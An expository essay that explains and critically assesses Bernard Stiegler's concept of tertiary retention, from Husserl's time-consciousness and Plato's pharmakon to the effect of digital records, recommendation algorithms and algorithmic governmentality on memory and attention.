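# Bernard Stiegler's concept of tertiary retention and its use for digital media, algorithms and AI

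## What are primary, secondary and tertiary retention?

Tertiary retention is memory stored in a material form outside the body, such as a text, a recording or a database. The term comes from Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), a French philosopher who took up philosophy during five years in prison, as he recounts in *Philosophising by Accident*. His main work is the series *Technics and Time*, whose first volume appeared in 1994. According to *A Summary of Bernard Stiegler, Technics and Time, 1*, by his translator Daniel Ross (2020), the series argues that technics, meaning tools and techniques of every kind, forms the horizon of human existence and that philosophers have suppressed this fact.

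Stiegler's retention is "tertiary" because it follows two kinds of memory that Edmund Husserl had already described. Husserl founded phenomenology, the study of how things appear to a conscious subject. He therefore asked what a mind must do for anything to appear to it as lasting or changing, and set aside time as it is measured by clocks and described by physics.

### Hearing a melody

Husserl's favourite example was a melody. If a listener were aware only of the note sounding at each instant, she would hear the notes in turn without hearing that one followed another, so she would not hear a melody.

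The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenology and Time-Consciousness* explains why Husserl rejected the idea that the listener hears a tune by remembering its earlier notes. Remembering brings a past moment back into the present, so the old notes would be present alongside the new one. The listener would hear a single note while recollecting the rest, which is not how people hear tunes. The explanation is also circular, because recognising a recollected note as past already requires the sense of the past that it is supposed to explain.

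Husserl's answer was that the present itself has some duration. LSE's *Experiencing Time* describes a listener as having, at any moment, a primal impression of the phase now happening, a retention of the phase just gone and a protention of the phase about to come. Stiegler calls this kind of retention "primary retention". It makes a sound into a note, because the previous tone, though now silent, still forms an interval with the current one. Protention is expectation. A wrong note startles listeners because they were expecting a different one.

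Secondary retention is memory in the ordinary sense. The listener who hums the tune on her way home is recalling it. She can start where she likes, skip a bar or stop, and she knows that the tune is over. During the concert, each note that had just passed stayed with her involuntarily, as part of the tune she was still hearing. Recall also depends on primary retention, since she could not remember a whole tune if she had not first heard its notes as connected.

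### How the past selects the present

In Husserl's early account, retention works the same way in every consciousness. Stiegler's first change was to make it selective. In *Nanjing Lectures 2016–2019*, Stiegler (2020) used the lecture he was giving as an example. If he asked his listeners ten minutes later to write down what he had said at the beginning, no two texts would match, because each listener had brought a different past to the same words. He argued that secondary retentions filter primary ones, so people's past experiences determine, without their choosing, which parts of the present they retain and how they connect those parts.

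Stiegler (2014) points out in *Organology of Dreams and Archi-Cinema* that a person's second encounter with an object differs from the first, because the first has become a memory that supplies new criteria of selection. He distinguishes two sorts of expectations stored in memory. Some are habits, which he calls stereotypes, and when selection follows these, the object becomes less vivid with each repetition. Others, which he calls "traumatypes", are expectations that the person has repressed, or that surface only in symptoms and fantasies. The person keeps finding something new in an object that stirs these.

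The lecture example is persuasive, but it proves less than Stiegler concludes from it. His listeners would be writing from memory ten minutes later, so their texts could differ because they remembered the lecture differently rather than because they heard it differently. He partly concedes this when he notes that people can write down only a fraction of what they retained.

It is also unclear how much of this Husserl would have accepted. Stiegler grants that the idea of selection is absent from Husserl's work on internal time-consciousness, but he finds it in the later *Phantasy, Image Consciousness, and Memory*. Husserl had a reason for the earlier position. On the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, the basic structure of time-consciousness does not vary between people, so two listeners can agree that a lecture lasted fifty minutes even if one found it slow and the other found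 it fast. Stiegler can probably accept this, because his claim is about which contents people retain, and people with the same basic structure can retain different contents.

### How supports condition the selection

Much of the past that shapes what the listener selects is not her own. She follows a lecture in words she did not invent, with the help of books by people she never met. Stiegler therefore makes a second change, arguing that the interplay between primary and secondary retention depends in turn on tertiary retention.

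Stiegler describes two ways in which it does so. External supports conserve the experience of earlier generations, so that a child enters a world already full of things and, through them, of words and customs. He calls the shared part of this stock collective secondary retentions. A phrase in common use is one, and some individual must once have said it first. Supports also hold an experience still so that people can repeat it. A spoken lecture passes, while notes on it lie on the page until the student turns them back into time by reading. When she rereads them the next evening she picks out points that she had missed. The notes are the same, but she has changed, and what she finds now becomes part of the memory with which she will hear the next lecture. (Stiegler rests his best-known argument on an exact repetition of this kind, the replaying of a sound recording.)

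He compresses the whole scheme into a formula for attention:

A = R3 (R/P)

A stands for attention, which he takes to include reasoning and thinking. R stands for a person's own retentions, primary and secondary together, and P for protentions. The slash marks the arrangement between the two. Attending to something means holding on to what has passed in light of what one expects. R3, tertiary retention, stands outside the bracket because the supports condition the entire relation inside it.

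The formula is shorthand and can't be used to calculate anything, since its letters don't stand for quantities, R3 is not a multiplier, and the slash does not mean division. In the same lectures, Stiegler also uses a slash in ST/SS, which stands for the way technical systems and social systems adjust to each other. The formula asserts that if the support changes, the relation between memory and expectation changes too, even for the same people faced with the same object. Stiegler calls the settled patterns that result attentional forms. He thinks of them on a large scale, and tells his Chinese audience, for example, that people in Asia attend to the world differently from Europeans, and the British differently from the French.

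### Inheritance through objects

Supports that carry the experience of the dead to the living are a form of inheritance. In *Anamnesis and Hypomnesis*, an essay for Ars Industrialis, the association he co-founded, Stiegler compares this inheritance with the two that biology recognises. The genome is the memory of the species, and the nervous system is the memory of the individual. Individual memory is lost at death because nothing an animal learns passes into its genes. Human beings also have a third memory, which is kept in the objects they make. Someone who shapes a flint leaves the organisation of the gesture in the stone, and a person born later can find it there and take it up.

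Stiegler calls this epiphylogenesis. The word combines "epigenetic", which here refers to an individual's experience rather than gene regulation, with "phylogenetic", which refers to the line of descent. What one individual has learned becomes a non-biological inheritance for the group.

Stiegler takes his evidence from the French palaeontologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who held that the human cortex had almost finished evolving by the time of the Neanderthals. Tools have changed enormously since then, so the changes must have accumulated somewhere other than in the body, and Stiegler places them in the objects themselves. This inference is reasonable, but it does not quite establish that a tool is a memory. Someone can learn the maker's technique from a flint only if they can already work out how to use or copy it, and part of that skill has to come from other people.

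The maker of a flint tool wanted to cut meat, and the stone kept a trace of the technique incidentally. People make paintings, writing and databases, by contrast, to keep or pass on something. Stiegler calls these mnemotechnics, or "hypomnesic" tertiary retentions, from the Greek word for a reminder. Patrick Crogan, in *Bernard Stiegler*, describes them as a specialisation of the memorial side that every tool has. Tertiary retention thus has a wide sense that includes tools such as hammers, and a narrow one that begins with the cave painters of the late Palaeolithic. Most of what Stiegler says about media concerns the narrow sense.

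### From the alphabet to the digital record

A single process, grammatization, links the supports in Stiegler's history. He took the term from Sylvain Auroux, a philosopher and historian of the language sciences who had used it for the rise of alphabetic writing. Stiegler widened it to cover any case in which people break a continuous flow into discrete units that they can record and reproduce. *For a Neganthropology* lists writing, the machine tool and digital technology among its stages. His accounts of when it began differ. The Ars Industrialis essay dates the proper conditions for it to the Neolithic, whereas his 2014 article dates its start to cave paintings some thirty thousand years ago.

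The alphabet breaks speech into fewer than thirty signs. A writer can use them to record a sentence so that a reader centuries later can recover it word for word, though without the speaker's tone and pace. Stiegler calls such a record orthothetic, from the Greek for "exact" and "positing". He does not claim to have a theory of all writing. He told an audience in Nanjing that the kind of tertiary retention involved in a Chinese character was a mystery to him because he could not read one.

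With the machine tool, grammatization moves from language to the body. Engineers break a worker's gesture into separate movements, and the machine repeats them. Photography, the phonograph (1877) and cinema (1895) then do for light and sound what the alphabet did for words. Someone who plays a record of the actress Sarah Bernhardt is certain of hearing her actual voice, not a description of it.

Stiegler places importance on the fact that people who learn to read the alphabet also learn to write it, so every reader is potentially an author. Analogue media are different, because a turntable does the decoding for its owner, who can play records without being able to make one. In his account, this allowed industry to divide society into a few producers of sounds and images and a mass of consumers. Digital networks partly undo this division because their users send as well as receive, and they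 also extend grammatization. Ars Industrialis' *Vocabulary* describes social networks as the grammatization of social relations, and Stiegler says the analytical work of the understanding is grammatized too, since algorithms now perform it on the traces that users leave.

### Remedy, poison and the loss of knowledge

The worry that external memory weakens its users dates back to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells how the god Theuth offered writing to King Thamus of Egypt. The king replied that writing would help people to be reminded of things, but not to remember them, and that those who relied on it would seem to know a great deal while knowing almost nothing. Plato calls writing a *pharmakon*, a Greek word that can mean either remedy or poison.

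Jacques Derrida, Stiegler's mentor, had argued in *Plato's Pharmacy* that Plato could not keep the living memory of the soul separate from the dead memory of writing. Stiegler agrees and finds proof in Plato's *Meno*, where a slave boy solves a geometry problem with the help of a figure drawn in the sand. The boy's thoughts slip away as he has them, but the figure keeps each step in view, so even the knowledge he seems to recover from within depends on a mark outside him. For Stiegler, such external supports therefore make knowledge possible as well as threatening it.

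Stiegler extends the term to every technique. Whether a support is a remedy or a poison depends largely on the practices that a society builds around it, such as schooling in the case of writing. He calls these practices therapeutics. His statements about the poison are in tension. In the first of his 2018 lectures, he says that a technology's toxicity comes from social arrangements and is not inherent in the technology, but in the second he refers to the "intrinsic toxicity" of all such supports. The most sensible reading is that any external memory can do harm, and that social arrangements determine how much.

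Stiegler calls this harm proletarianization. He takes the word from Marx, but for him a proletarian is above all someone whose knowledge has passed into a technical system, whatever that person earns. His model is the craftsman who now tends a machine that contains his skill, and who no longer needs to understand it. Stiegler sees this as a repeat of the loss described in the *Phaedrus*, with the machine in place of writing.

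He then applies the model to each industrial support. In the nineteenth century, the machine tool took from workers their *savoir-faire*, the knowledge of how to make and do things. In the twentieth, broadcasting took from consumers their *savoir-vivre*, the knowledge of how to live. Parents had passed this knowledge to their children, but marketing replaced it with ready-made behaviour. The digital record threatens a third kind of knowledge, the ability to theorise. Stiegler cites Chris Anderson's article "The End of Theory", which claimed that masses of data had made the scientific method obsolete. Stiegler accepts that something like this is happening but denies that it is inevitable.

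The evidence for the three losses varies greatly in strength. The first has a long record, going back to Adam Smith's remarks in 1776 on what machinery does to the worker's mind. The second is a claim about an entire culture, which the lectures illustrate more than they prove. As for the third, Anderson's article is advocacy and does not show that scientists have stopped making theories.

"Loss" may also be the wrong word. Stiegler gives the example of someone who misplaces her mobile phone and discovers that she no longer knows her friends' numbers. The Ars Industrialis essay first calls this a loss of memory and then, more precisely, a displacement, since the numbers still exist in an apparatus. Stiegler treats memory as a political matter because the companies that run such services can organise and control what is stored there.

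## Does external memory shape thought, or only store it?

Nobody disputes that a phone stores its owner's numbers. Stiegler thinks that external memory does a great deal more. He says that it "conditions" thought, a word that covers three claims of rising strength:

- The influence claim: external supports affect what people think about and how they do it.
- The knowledge claim: some kinds of knowledge, such as geometry, could not have arisen without external supports.
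- The experience claim: without external supports there would be no human experience at all, not even the hearing of a tune.

Few people would deny the influence claim, and historical evidence can count for or against the knowledge claim. Stiegler's philosophy depends on the experience claim, since *Transcendental imagination in a thousand points* (Stiegler, 2018) counts technical memory among the conditions of all consciousness.

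Stiegler denies that his account makes him a determinist. In his Nanjing lectures, he says that technics conditions thinking without determining it, because an artefact opens up a range of possibilities, from the worst to the best. The alphabet, for example, allowed people to write down a proof or a slander without determining which they would write. Roberts (2012), in *Technics, individuation and tertiary memory*, defends him by arguing that if technics includes every artefact, it is inseparable from culture and so cannot act on culture from outside as a cause. But if the two are inseparable, it is hard to see what observation could show that one conditions the other.

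### Hearing the same record twice

Stiegler argues that Thomas Edison's phonograph gave people an experience that nobody had had before, that of hearing exactly the same performance again. His argument can be set out as follows:

Premise 1: A recording lets one person hear an identical performance twice.

Premise 2: She hears it differently the second time.

Premise 3: The sound has not changed, so the difference comes from her, and chiefly from her memory of the first hearing.

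Conclusion: Memory selects what she takes in while she is perceiving.

Comparing two hearings by the same listener improves on the lecture example, where Stiegler compared different listeners and relied on what they wrote down later. It is still not conclusive, since the listener may be less tired the second time and has only a faded memory of the first hearing. But anyone who has first noticed a song's bass line on the third playing will probably accept the point.

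The conclusion, however, is about the listener's own memory. The recording helps demonstrate the selection, as a microscope reveals bacteria that were already there, but the premises don't imply that it causes the selection. Several of Stiegler's readers take the argument this way. The media theorist Mark Hansen writes that recording "lays bare" the structure of time consciousness. Lindberg (2024), in *Blockbusters and the Art House Cinema of Consciousness*, likewise holds that consciousness was like cinema from the start and that the invention of cinema only revealed this. Stiegler seems to agree, since in the third volume of *Technics and Time* (published in English as Stiegler 2010) he attributes to time a "cinematic nature" that precedes cinema.

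In his 2014 article, Stiegler also claims that identical repetition created a new form of attention, which he dates to 1877 and connects with the music of Arnold Schönberg. The evidence for this claim is good. *Bernard Stiegler's Love of Music* (Lindberg, 2024) reports Stiegler's example of Charlie Parker, who in effect had two instruments, the saxophone and the phonograph. Jazz musicians could replay a recorded solo, cut it up or change its speed, and then improvise on what they had learned. Listeners also lost some competence, because recording let them have music at home without reading a score or playing an instrument.

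According to Stiegler, listeners before 1877 had other supports. Instruments make the same sound repeatable, and he dates the oldest known ones to at least 40,000 years ago. The notation that Guido d'Arezzo introduced around the year 1000 let musicians in different towns play the same work, though never the same performance. Instruments and scores had therefore trained the ears of a listener in 1800, even if she could not read music.

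But people could presumably sing before they made instruments. Lindberg suspects that music began with humming, clapping and stamping, which left no trace. If those singers heard a tune as a tune, they did so without any external musical support. Stiegler could reply that they had tools and language, and he classes language as technics. That reply preserves his claim about experience, but only by counting speech, which leaves no object behind, as "external support". The argument then no longer depends on the phonograph.

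Infants raise a similar difficulty. Stiegler's answer is that a baby's first retentions and expectations connect with its mother's through what the British psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott called the "transitional object", such as a blanket or toy, to which a small child becomes attached. But newborns can recognise their mother's voice months before they grow attached to a blanket, so some retention seems to come before the transitional object.

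### Writing and the geometer

Stiegler's argument about geometry starts from Husserl's "The Origin of Geometry" (1936). Torrez (2020), in *Reflexiones sobre la retención terciaria*, explains that Husserl was trying to work out how a geometrical idea that first arises in one person's mind becomes a truth that anyone can find again. Conversation accounts for part of this, because one geometer can lead another through the reasoning. For the truth to outlast both of them, someone has to write it down, so that a later reader can make it evident to herself.

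Stiegler builds on this:

Premise 1: A proof convinces only someone who can check that each step follows from the earlier ones.

Premise 2: Geometry is cumulative, so later geometers need the steps exactly as their predecessors set them out.

Premise 3: Speech passes and memory alters it, whereas alphabetic writing preserves a statement word for word.

Conclusion: Alphabetic writing made geometry possible as a cumulative science of proof.

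Suppose that Thales, whom ancient writers credited with some of the first Greek proofs, is trying to show that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. If he has written his reasoning down, he can go back from the fifth step to the second and find that he assumed what he meant to prove. A pupil can make the same check after Thales's death. The text stays the same, but each reader may find something new in it. Stiegler calls this "différantial identity", adapting a term of Derrida's. The example is hypothetical, since no work by Thales survives and ancient authors were unsure whether he wrote anything.

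This is Stiegler's best argument, and it supports the knowledge claim. It is hard to imagine Euclid's *Elements* surviving intact for centuries through memory alone. The argument does not extend to the experience claim, because people who have never seen a proof still hear melodies. It also does not quite establish that the writing had to be alphabetic. A single proof may need only speech and a drawing that stays in view, as with the slave boy in the *Meno*.

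Torrez notes that Husserl's text traces geometry back to practical techniques, such as measuring fields and roads, which every culture already had before anyone turned them into theory. Stiegler could have used this passage, since it puts technique before science, but he does not include it in his references to the text.

### Alphabets and Chinese characters

In Nanjing, Stiegler went further and linked types of writing to types of mathematics. He said that Greek letters made a geometry of proof possible and that Chinese characters made the development of algebra possible. He relied on Nicolas Fréret, an eighteenth-century French scholar who held that Chinese characters stand directly for ideas. According to Fréret, speakers of different languages can understand the characters, just as mathematicians from different countries can follow the same algebraic signs.

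Stiegler is "sure" that Chinese algebra arose from the kind of memory that Chinese characters involve, although he admits that he cannot read them. He offers no example of a mathematician whose work depended on the form of the script.

Fréret's description is also misleading. Most Chinese characters combine an element that hints at the meaning with one that hints at the sound. Derrida made a similar point about cuneiform, which he described as both ideogrammatic and phonetic. In Roberts's account in *Stiegler Reading Derrida*, Stiegler replies that exact writing differs from pictographs because a reader needs only the code. To understand a pictographic tablet, she must also know about the events it records. This distinction is useful, but it does not separate Greek from Chinese, because someone who has learned classical Chinese can read about events she knew nothing of.

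The mathematics fits no better. Stiegler himself brings up a diagram from the *Zhou Bi*, the earliest surviving Chinese text on astronomy and mathematics. It shows a square whose side is the longest side, c, of a right-angled triangle. Inside are four copies of the triangle, arranged around a small square. If the shorter sides are a and b, each triangle has an area of ab/2 and the small square has sides of length b − a. Adding the pieces gives:

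c² = 4(ab/2) + (b − a)² = 2ab + b² − 2ab + a² = a² + b²

If the sides are 3 and 4, the four triangles have a total area of 24 and the small square adds 1, for a total of 25, or 5². The same cutting works for any right-angled triangle, so the figure seems to contain a general proof of what Europeans call Pythagoras's theorem. Joseph Needham, the historian of Chinese science, nevertheless held that Chinese geometry had no demonstrations proper, and Stiegler mentions the debate without settling it. A Greek geometer would certainly have wanted an argument that the pieces fit together as they appear to. But in the third century Liu Hui wrote justifications, in Chinese characters, for the procedures in a classic Chinese mathematical text.

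Algebra did not need characters either. Al-Khwarizmi, whose ninth-century book gave the subject its name, wrote in Arabic script and spelled out his equations in words. The Etruscans had an alphabet but left no tradition of geometrical proof. Stiegler can accept the Etruscan case, since a condition need not produce its result every time. Liu Hui's work is harder for him to explain, because it shows reasoned mathematics developing without the proposed condition.

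### A test among the Vai

The effect of writing on the mind is hard to measure because most people learn to read at school, where they also learn much else. In *The Psychology of Literacy*, Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole (1981) avoided this problem by studying the Vai people of Liberia. The Vai have their own script, invented in the nineteenth century, in which each sign stands for a syllable. Adults usually learned it outside school, from a friend or relative, and used it for letters and records. Some Vai had instead learned Arabic script to study the Qur'an, and others had learned English at government schools.

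Scribner and Cole could therefore compare people who had one or more kinds of literacy with people who could not read. They asked participants to sort objects into categories, remember lists, solve logical puzzles and talk about language. If writing itself transformed thought, readers of the Vai script should have done better than non-readers on all these tasks.

In Scribner and Cole's study of the Vai, English schooling brought the clearest gains on reasoning tasks, particularly when people had to explain their answers in words. Literacy in the Vai script had narrower effects. People who could read it were better, for instance, at understanding speech broken into syllables and at explaining a board game to someone who could not see it, which resembles writing a clear letter. Students of the Qur'an did well at recalling a list that grew by one item at a time, which is much how they would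 have learned verses. Scribner and Cole concluded that people gain the skills they practise with a script, and that literacy has no single general effect.

These results support a modest form of the influence claim, but they count against the idea that learning an exact script is enough to make a person more logical. Stiegler can reasonably reply that he thinks the effects of a support depend on the practices around it, and schooling is his own example. His claim about geometry also concerns a tradition that lasted for centuries, whereas most Vai readers used their script for everyday correspondence. But if the practices matter, some of the effect comes from the teaching rather than the support.

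### Counting to a thousand

The Vai study cannot test the experience claim because the people who could not read still had tools, houses and a language. No group of humans has ever lived without these things, so there is no comparison group. Stiegler therefore has to rely on a philosophical argument, which he finds in Immanuel Kant.

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant described three acts of combination, or syntheses, that a mind must perform to experience an object. Someone counting five strokes on a page runs through them one at a time (apprehension). She keeps bringing back the strokes she has already counted, since otherwise each would seem like the first (reproduction). She also grasps that together they make up one number (recognition). Stiegler matches these syntheses to primary retention, secondary retention and protention, and argues that they presuppose a fourth, technical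 synthesis.

His case depends on what Kant called a schema. As Beaubois, in *Un schématisme pratique de l'imagination*, explains, a schema is not itself an image. It is a method for giving a concept its image. Five dots make a good picture of five, but nobody can picture a thousand dots and tell them from 999. What she has for a thousand is a way of getting there. Filled out, the argument is:

Premise 1: To think of a large number, a person needs a procedure, because she cannot picture it.

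Premise 2: People acquire and carry out such procedures with external aids, such as fingers, pebbles, notches and written numerals.

Conclusion: The imagination that Kant took to be prior to all experience depends on technical memory.

The premises give good reason to think that advanced arithmetic needs external aids, which is another instance of the knowledge claim. But the conclusion goes well beyond arithmetic. Seeing a cup or hearing three notes does not require numerals, so Stiegler needs a separate reason to think that every schema works like the one for a thousand.

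A Kantian can also object that notches on a stick are a tally only for someone who can already perform all three syntheses, by going through the notches, holding them in mind together and recognising the total. Stiegler answers that mind and tool emerged together. Roberts quotes him from the first volume of *Technics and Time* as saying that "the interior is constituted in exteriorization". This is plausible as a hypothesis about human evolution, but Kant was asking what experience requires, and a history of how people came to have it does not obviously answer that question.

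Stiegler also argues from cinema. The German philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno had complained that the film industry took over schematism from its audiences. Stiegler replies that an industry could do so only because schemas had always depended on technical memory. This doesn't follow, because something can take over a mental faculty without having been a condition of it, as alcohol can take over a person's judgement for an evening.

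### Husserl's objection

Husserl would have put consciousness first. Lindberg's article on cinema gives his example of a nineteenth-century painting, which preserves something the painter saw. A person looking at it today becomes conscious of an image, but the image is not her memory. On this view, every record comes from one consciousness and needs another to interpret it. Torrez finds a similar position in Kazimierz Twardowski, a Polish philosopher who discussed the phonograph in 1912. The grooves preserve a shout only in the sense that they can produce another one like it. Twardowski thought it was likewise an illusion that thoughts exist in books, since they exist only in minds.

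Stiegler replies that earlier records have already shaped the interpreting mind. Crogan (2013) defends this reply in *'Passing, Swirling, Spinning'*. He argues that Husserl strictly separated the moment before a melody from its first note because Husserl wanted perception to provide evidence uncoloured by memory or imagination. To show why this separation fails, Crogan played his audience a video of aikido practice. People watch such a clip with expectations formed by martial arts films and other YouTube videos, so perception and memory are not completely separate, though they still differ.

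Crogan's example shows that primary and secondary retention are not strictly separate, though Husserl could accept this and keep his main point. The films influence the viewer through her secondary retention, because she once watched them and retains something of them. A film she has never seen can influence her only through people or things she has encountered.

Torrez adds that tertiary retention is not retention in Husserl's sense, because retention belongs to the structure of consciousness and a disc does not. Stiegler's idea is closer to what the late Husserl called sedimentation, the settling of meaning into cultural products that people can use without recovering its original sense. Torrez also cites the philosopher Elsa Boyer, who suggests the term "tertiary perception" because a recording provides a new hearing. Torrez still finds Stiegler's borrowing legitimate, as a combination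 of Husserl's early work on time with his late work on geometry. But calling a disc a "retention" makes it sound like the same kind of thing as holding on to a note, which is part of what Stiegler has to prove.

### Derrida's wider trace

Stiegler took from Derrida the idea that no inner life exists untouched by external marks. Derrida called such a mark a trace, but he used the word for far more than technics. In *Of Grammatology* he applied it to everything from genetic inscription and the behaviour of an amoeba to electronic card indexes. Stiegler objects that this blurs the differences between primary, secondary and tertiary retention, and that Derrida explained the logic of external marks but neglected their history.

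Roberts takes Derrida's side. Stiegler treats the first tools as a rupture, after which human life becomes bound up with non-living things. Roberts answers that DNA already connects an organism to its dead ancestors, so the rupture looks like the old opposition between nature and culture renamed. Stiegler can reply that a tool or a text can transmit what an individual has learned, while genes do not. This difference is real even if genetic and technical inheritance are continuous, but it does not show that experience began at the rupture. Derrida's concept of the trace also leaves room for retention in animals that make nothing.

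Roberts also doubts that Stiegler can have a theory of technics at all, because if technics makes all knowledge possible, it cannot simply be one more thing that people know about. Derrida raised this objection in his published interviews with Stiegler, and Roberts thinks Stiegler never really answered it. Stiegler could answer that linguists use language to study language, and their results are no worse for it. This answer works best for the influence and knowledge claims, which historians can investigate case by case. But a list of inventions cannot show that technics is a condition of every possible experience, and Stiegler often moves between historical investigation and arguments about the conditions of experience as if they were the same kind of inquiry.

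Roberts's last objection is that a written mark cannot be what first gives people a relation to time, because it already involves one. A written letter counts as the same letter only because people can repeat it on another occasion, for another reader. Stiegler's best response is again that neither the person nor the object comes first. But if each depends on the other, a flint or a phonograph record has no priority over the consciousness that uses it, and Stiegler cannot claim against Husserl that technical objects are the foundation of the experience of time.

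## What changes when the external memory is a database or an algorithm?

People leave traces by accident, as the maker of a flint tool did, and a database can record them on purpose. Someone who streams a song only wants to hear it, but the service logs the play, and a program can search and count the log entries. In *On the Synthesis of Social Memories* (2016), the philosopher Yuk Hui calls this kind of recorded behaviour a "live archive". He argues that digital networks combine the memory people leave in the things they use with the memory they deliberately build in archives and monuments.

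Stiegler calls such records digital tertiary retention. People leave these traces while doing something else, and programs can use them in calculations that finish before anyone could have thought the matter through.

Digital systems record far more data as a by-product of use than people write on purpose. In *What Is a Digital Object?*, Hui (2012) quotes the computer scientist Michael Franklin, who compared a tweet, then at most 140 characters typed by a person, with the thousands of bytes of log data that a single click or video view generates. Programs can then make new records from this data without anyone reading it, whereas books led to more books only through people who read them. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, Stiegler describes the computer as an organ of automated categorization, which produces digital tertiary retentions from other digital tertiary retentions.

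Stiegler says that digital signals travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, some four million times faster than nerve impulses. The comparison is slightly beside the point, since how long people take to decide depends on much more than the speed of their nerves. Speed can determine the outcome in financial markets, where programs trade with one another, but a music service could work out its suggestions overnight and still have them ready before the listener had thought about what to play.

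### From a play log to a suggestion

Suppose a listener plays forty pieces after ten in the evening over a month. For each one, the service logs the title, the starting time and how many seconds she heard. This log is a tertiary retention in the plainest sense, because it keeps a record of evenings she may have forgotten.

A program then sorts the log into instrumental pieces and songs. She let 27 of the 30 instrumental pieces finish, a rate of 0.9, and four of the ten songs, a rate of 0.4. These two rates make a crude profile of her, which she did not write and has probably never seen.

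The program predicts what she will do next from other people's logs. It finds 200 listeners with similar late-evening habits who have heard a piano piece that is new to her. Of these, 170 let it finish, so the program estimates a 0.85 chance that she will too. The highest-scoring new song gets only 0.45. When the last piece she chose ends at five past eleven, the service starts the piano piece before she has decided what to hear next or whether to go to bed.

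Her response goes back into the log. Suppose the service picks 20 instrumental pieces in this way and she, busy with a novel, lets 18 of them run to the end. Her rate is still 0.9, since (27 + 18)/(30 + 20) = 45/50 = 0.9. It now seems to rest on more evidence, although the service chose 20 of the 50 pieces. Her rate for songs cannot rise if the service has stopped playing them to her.

Stiegler is referring to this loop when he says that companies can use personal data to intervene almost immediately in people's memories and, through these, in their expectations. The piano piece is now part of the listener's past, so it will affect what she notices in the next piece she hears. Stiegler contrasts this use of data with broadcasting, which gathered its audience into a crowd by giving everyone the same programme. He says personalization makes it possible to control the members of a network remotely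 and individually.

"Control" is too strong for this example. The listener can skip the piece, and by the program's estimate there is a 15 per cent chance that she won't finish it. A friend who knew her taste might also have put on a record before she asked.

Stiegler's use of "protention" also makes the suggestion sound more intrusive than it is. Once the piano piece has begun, she expects its next note just as Husserl's listener did, and the service has not affected that expectation. It made its suggestion before she had formed a wish to hear one thing rather than another, which happens more slowly. Stiegler calls both the expectation and the wish protention, and in a 2014 debate he used the word as an equivalent for desire. His account of digital media mostly concerns the slower kind, where his case is more plausible because people sometimes find out what they want only when nobody has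 yet supplied it.

### Understanding and reason

Stiegler uses Kant's distinction between understanding and reason to explain what the listener loses. In Stiegler's version, understanding is analytic and breaks experience down to sort it under concepts, while reason is synthetic and brings the results together to decide. Reason is therefore the faculty concerned with ends, or what is worth aiming at. He argues that algorithms have automated the understanding and now work so fast that they bypass reason.

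He does not think that automating the understanding would have troubled Kant. Leibniz had already designed a calculating machine, and if analysis follows rules, a machine can carry it out. The problem arises when people treat the result as a decision. The program in the example can estimate which piece the listener is likely to finish, but that estimate doesn't settle whether she would be better off with silence, or with music she would dislike at first and later love.

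Kant divided the work somewhat differently, since he held that the understanding performs syntheses too, but the distinction between calculating and choosing ends does not depend on getting Kant right. A more serious difficulty is that someone at the company has already chosen an end for the program, which is to look for pieces that listeners finish, presumably because those listeners keep their subscriptions. Reason is therefore still part of the process, but other people exercised it earlier, for their own purposes, and the listener had no say.

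Stiegler uses the distinction between understanding and reason to criticize Chris Anderson's "The End of Theory" (2008). He argued that Anderson had erased the difference between fact and law by replacing theories with correlations. A judge who knows that people commit crimes does not conclude that the law has failed, because a law is a promise about how people will try to live. Stiegler thinks that mathematicians and philosophers rely on the same difference whenever they ask what ought to follow rather than what happens. The listener in the play log finishes nine in ten instrumental pieces, but that fact does not imply that she ought to hear more of them.

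This is a good reply to anyone who would decide what to do from a correlation alone. It is less effective against Anderson, who was writing about how scientists predict and explain. A scientist could give up theories altogether and still agree that facts do not settle questions of value. To answer Anderson's claim about science, Stiegler needs a case in which correlations failed because nobody understood what produced them.

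Stiegler's example is Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who testified to Congress in October 2008, four months after Anderson's article appeared. In *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016), Stiegler says Greenspan admitted that he had been wrong to let economic reasoning be automated, and that the models used only about twenty years of data. Stiegler concludes that "we gained in understanding but we lost in reasoning". Because improbable things happen, someone has to be able to step outside the model and decide.

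The testimony does show that a model fitted to good years predicts bad years poorly. But Greenspan was not answering Anderson, and the models that failed came out of economic theory, so their failure is little evidence of what happens when people abandon theory. Greenspan also suggested that models fitted to periods of stress would have done better, which is a call for better analysis. Stiegler reads the testimony both as a confession and as an excuse. In a note to his neganthropology essay, he takes Greenspan to be excusing himself by claiming that nobody could theorise an automated economy and that he therefore had no responsibility to act. Greenspan may have been both confessing and making excuses, but only the confession supports the argument against Anderson.

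### The debate with Antoinette Rouvroy

Stiegler told the Greenspan story in October 2014 at his seminar at the Centre Pompidou in Paris, in reply to a talk by the Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy. She and Thomas Berns had coined the term "algorithmic governmentality" for steering conduct through data profiles and predictions instead of laws or argument.

Rouvroy explained algorithmic governmentality by comparing it with law. People can still steal when a law forbids it, and if a thief is tried, the court may have to interpret the law or hear a challenge to it. Algorithmic governmentality instead rearranges people's surroundings so that some acts become impossible or never occur to them. She calls this pre-emption and distinguishes it from prevention, which acts on the causes of behaviour. If nobody can disobey a rule, no case reaches court and nobody has a chance to contest it.

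Rouvroy's examples are more troubling than a piano piece. Insurers could search online forums for signs that an applicant suffers domestic violence, then charge her more because she is more likely to die young. The price might accurately reflect her risk, but Rouvroy thinks society ought to share that risk. She also described software that advises judges on early release. Judges can ignore the advice, but those who do take personal responsibility if the prisoner reoffends.

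Enthusiasts for big data say that it will eventually include everything. Rouvroy named three things that escape it:

- The past that never happened. Recording captures events, but history is also full of abandoned projects and unrealised utopias on which people can still draw.
- The future, in the sense of what people could do but have not done. She cites Spinoza's remark that nobody knows what a body can do.
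- Misery and pity, which make the difference between a human judge and a robot judge.

Stiegler answered that everything can be digitised, and that the real question is whether everything can be reduced to calculation. He and Rouvroy were to some extent using "digitised" differently. For Stiegler, something can be digitised if it can leave a digital trace, and a library can scan the plans for a utopia that nobody built. Rouvroy allowed that works of art preserve traces of such projects. Her point about pity is harder to answer this way. A court can store a prisoner's plea for mercy as a file, but the file does not contain anyone's pity, and a judge has to read the plea and be moved by it. Stiegler's own distinction helps her here, since reading the plea is interpretation and scoring it is calculation.

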